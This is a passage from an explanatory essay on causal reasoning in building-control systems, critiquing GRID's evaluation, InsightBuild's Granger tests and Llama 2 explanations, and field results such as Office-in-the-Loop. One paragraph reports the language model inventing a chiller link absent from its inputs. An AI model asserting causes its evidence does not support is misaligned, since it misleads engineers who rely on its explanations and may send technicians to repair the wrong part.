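The full system scored highest in five settings, but these results probably overstate how well it would do in an unfamiliar building. GRID stops as soon as its links exactly match the correct set, a rule an engineer could use only by already knowing the correct links. Real interventions were impossible for the building records, so Ehsan and colleagues trained a program on the records to predict what an intervention would do. If the records contain a misleading correlation, the program can reproduce it. In a separate comparison on the large simulation, a version without interventions or data updates scored 0.634, close to the full system's 0.650, so the benefit of intervening there is uncertain.

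GRID also uses a lenient rule for individual links, keeping a link if its effect exceeds a threshold in at least one of three tests. If noise alone exceeded the threshold in 10% of tests, a nonexistent link would still pass 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the time. Averaging the effect across the three tests would reduce the influence of noise.

GRID uses the size of an effect but ignores its direction, which is a more serious problem for checking rules. In the hot-weather trials, opening the damper raised the temperature by 0.9 degrees. GRID would correctly record that the damper affects temperature, but that is consistent with the model's false rule, which is wrong only about the direction of the change. An engineer could fix this by keeping the sign. GRID already measures the difference between the two settings and discards the sign only when it compares that difference with the threshold.

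Ehsan and colleagues report a cost of zero for GRID's interventions in four of the six settings. Their formula counts lost comfort and extra energy only for links that the system wrongly kept, so a system that keeps no false links scores zero however much its tests disturbed people. The office testbed waited at least five minutes between interventions and allowed ten minutes for conditions to settle. That may be long enough for the air near a heater, but probably not for heat stored in walls.

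### Prediction without intervention

Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and Ramnath (2025), in *InsightBuild*, look for the causes of sudden rises in a building's energy use without changing anything in the building. They use *Granger tests*, which check whether the past values of one variable help to predict another. For variables x and y, the test compares two equations:

yₜ = a₁yₜ₋₁ + a₂yₜ₋₂ + a₃yₜ₋₃ + error

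yₜ = a₁yₜ₋₁ + a₂yₜ₋₂ + a₃yₜ₋₃ + b₁xₜ₋₁ + b₂xₜ₋₂ + b₃xₜ₋₃ + error

A variable x "Granger-causes" y if adding past values of x improves the prediction of y by more than chance would explain. Despite the name, this shows only that x helps predict y. Suppose a turnstile at a building's entrance counts people as they arrive, and the air conditioning uses more electricity once they are inside. The count would help predict the building's energy use, but disconnecting the counter wouldn't save any electricity.

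Real causes can also fail the test. When a controller holds a room's temperature almost perfectly steady, past heating may barely help predict the temperature, for the same reason that the output of Kennaway's simulated controller was almost uncorrelated with the variable it controlled.

InsightBuild ranks the variables that pass its causal tests and sends at most three of them to Llama 2, which writes the explanation. Guha Neogi and colleagues compared InsightBuild's top cause with labels from experts and maintenance records. It matched the labels for 84.7% of the energy spikes in two Google offices and 80.0% in an office building in Berkeley. A language model without the causal tests scored 61.3% and 57.0%.

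Most of the improvement comes from the ranking. Naming the top variable, without an explanation, was right 82.0% of the time. With three random variables instead, the trained language model's accuracy fell to 65.3%. This is good evidence that Granger tests help to find what experts would blame. It doesn't show that removing the cause would have prevented the spike, because nobody tested that.

Unrelated variables can also pass these tests by chance. InsightBuild checks every ordered pair of variables, using about 24 readings for each spike. With 20 variables there are 380 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, about 19 would pass even if none of the variables were related. A later step removes some indirect links, but it isn't designed to remove these chance results.

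The language model can also add causal links. In one example, energy use in a Google office rose by 35% at 2 p.m., and InsightBuild gave the model two causes: more people in one zone and a higher temperature there. The model added that the chiller had run at higher capacity as a result. This could be true, but it wasn't among the causes the model received, and the flow of chilled water hadn't changed. An engineer could check the claim against the chiller's power readings.

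### What buildings can rely on so far

Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and found no system ready for routine use. They judged three to be close and the other 63 suitable only for research. Of the 15 studies of control, 12 took place entirely in simulation. The review covers only peer-reviewed work published by March 2026, so it may not reflect the newest systems. A single reviewer made all the classifications.

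The strongest field result came from Office-in-the-Loop, a system in which a language model chose temperature settings for a real office using sensor data and feedback from the people working there. Bhatt and colleagues report that, over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks, the system cut energy use by 47.9% and dissatisfaction with comfort by 26.3%. These figures measure the performance of the whole controller and don't show which of its causal rules were true, since a controller can save energy even if some of its rules are false.

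The review also describes a fault detector whose accuracy rose from 29.5% to nearly 100% after training on labelled examples. Its causal reasoning could still be wrong even when it named the right fault. A test that scores only the label would miss these errors, and a technician who relied on the explanation might repair the wrong part.

Neubauer and colleagues recommend that a language model advise while a conventional controller enforces physical limits, with a fallback that works without the model. Ordinary code could keep the damper at its minimum whenever the outdoor air is warmer than the room, whatever the model writes. That code also relies on a causal rule and would fail if the motor ran backwards, so the engineer should test it with the same kind of trial.
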